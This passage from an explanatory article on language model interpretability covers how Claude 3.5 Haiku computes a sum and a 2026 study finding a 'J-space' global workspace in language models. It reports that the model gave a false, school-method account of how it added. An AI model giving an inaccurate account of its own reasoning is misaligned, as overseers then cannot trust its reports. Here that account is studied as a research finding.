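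It is much less clear that gradient descent caused the difference. The evolved network grew from smaller ones, had no fixed target, and descended from networks whose offspring people had repeatedly liked. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a fixed target would also produce fractured networks, and that gradient descent used in other ways might not. The trained network also learned from a single picture. Language models are trained on text in which the same regularity appears in thousands of contexts, which may favour a single mechanism that works in all of them.

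Kumar and colleagues offer thin evidence from language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese in three out of three. The model could have separate mechanisms for adding different things, or one mechanism that somehow failed when the things were animals. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such failures become harder to find in larger models, but say the fracture could persist inside them. If so, researchers can only test the hypothesis by examining the models' internal representations.

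### How a language model adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers, including the sum 36 + 59. According to TechSpot, one part of the network estimates the size of the answer as "92ish". Another part works on the final digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the answer must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the final digits and carrying the 1.

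Each of these parallel routes does a different part of the job, so they are not necessarily fractured. The same study also found shared processing, which is close to the opposite of fracture. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, it first used circuits common to all the languages to find the idea of bigness, then produced a word in the right language.

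The false explanation is less surprising given how the model learned. Its training text contains both correct sums and people's descriptions of how to add. Training corrects the model's predictions of both, but the loss does not require the description to match the model's own computation. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) points out that people also invent explanations of their own mental processes.

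### A workspace that nobody designed

According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain happens in specialised circuits outside awareness. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic reported something similar in language models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that disposes a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

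$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activity at that layer and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the activity at the last layer, which determines the next word. The average covers a thousand texts and all later positions in each. Backpropagation computes these derivatives, but here they aren't used to change the weights. The result gives a direction of activity for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can express.

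They then exchanged one concept for another in the J-space and left the rest of the activity alone.

| Task | Swap | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 becomes 6 |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Still fluent Spanish |

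In 50 questions that depended on an unstated intermediate step, such as "spider", swapping that step for another produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the strongest J-space activity over many layers reduced the model's accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero, but it still did well on multiple-choice tests. The model keeps count of the characters in a line so that it can break the line in the right place, and this count appears in the J-space only when the question requires it.

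The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then replaced that item's representation with another's. Swapping only the J-space part, typically 6–7% of the representation's variance, brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%. If the content of the human workspace is also a small share of brain activity, a model could predict most of a brain recording and still miss the part that matters for reasoning.

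The method can only find concepts that have a one-token name, and some of its readings make no sense. In a broader test, where the same swap had to work for several different questions, it succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. The link to speech is partly built in, because the researchers selected activity for its effect on words, but that alone would not explain why the same activity carries unstated steps of reasoning. The introduction to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

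Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the neuronal version of the theory and wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, see many parallels with the brain. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible reasoning. They also list differences. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long axons, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing. Entry into the human workspace is all-or-nothing, and the evidence for this in the model is still incomplete. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the mixture, but the activity switched sharply to one country or the other a little over a third of the way through the network.

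The finding makes it more plausible that a workspace is useful to any system that has to reason flexibly, whether or not it is built like a brain. It is not evidence that the brain learns by gradient descent, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Some of the resemblance may simply come from the training data, because the model learned from text by people, who write about what has entered their own workspaces.

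The workspace was present in the base model before any reward training, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. But the prediction error for each token depends only on the probabilities the model gives, so a network that carried the 1, or one that had no workspace, would receive the same errors at its output if it gave the same probabilities. Which of these networks training produces also depends on the layout, the data and the starting weights, just as these affect which goal it produces among those that fit a given reward. Someone who knew all three exactly could rerun the training and get the same network, but would still have to look inside it to find out how it adds.
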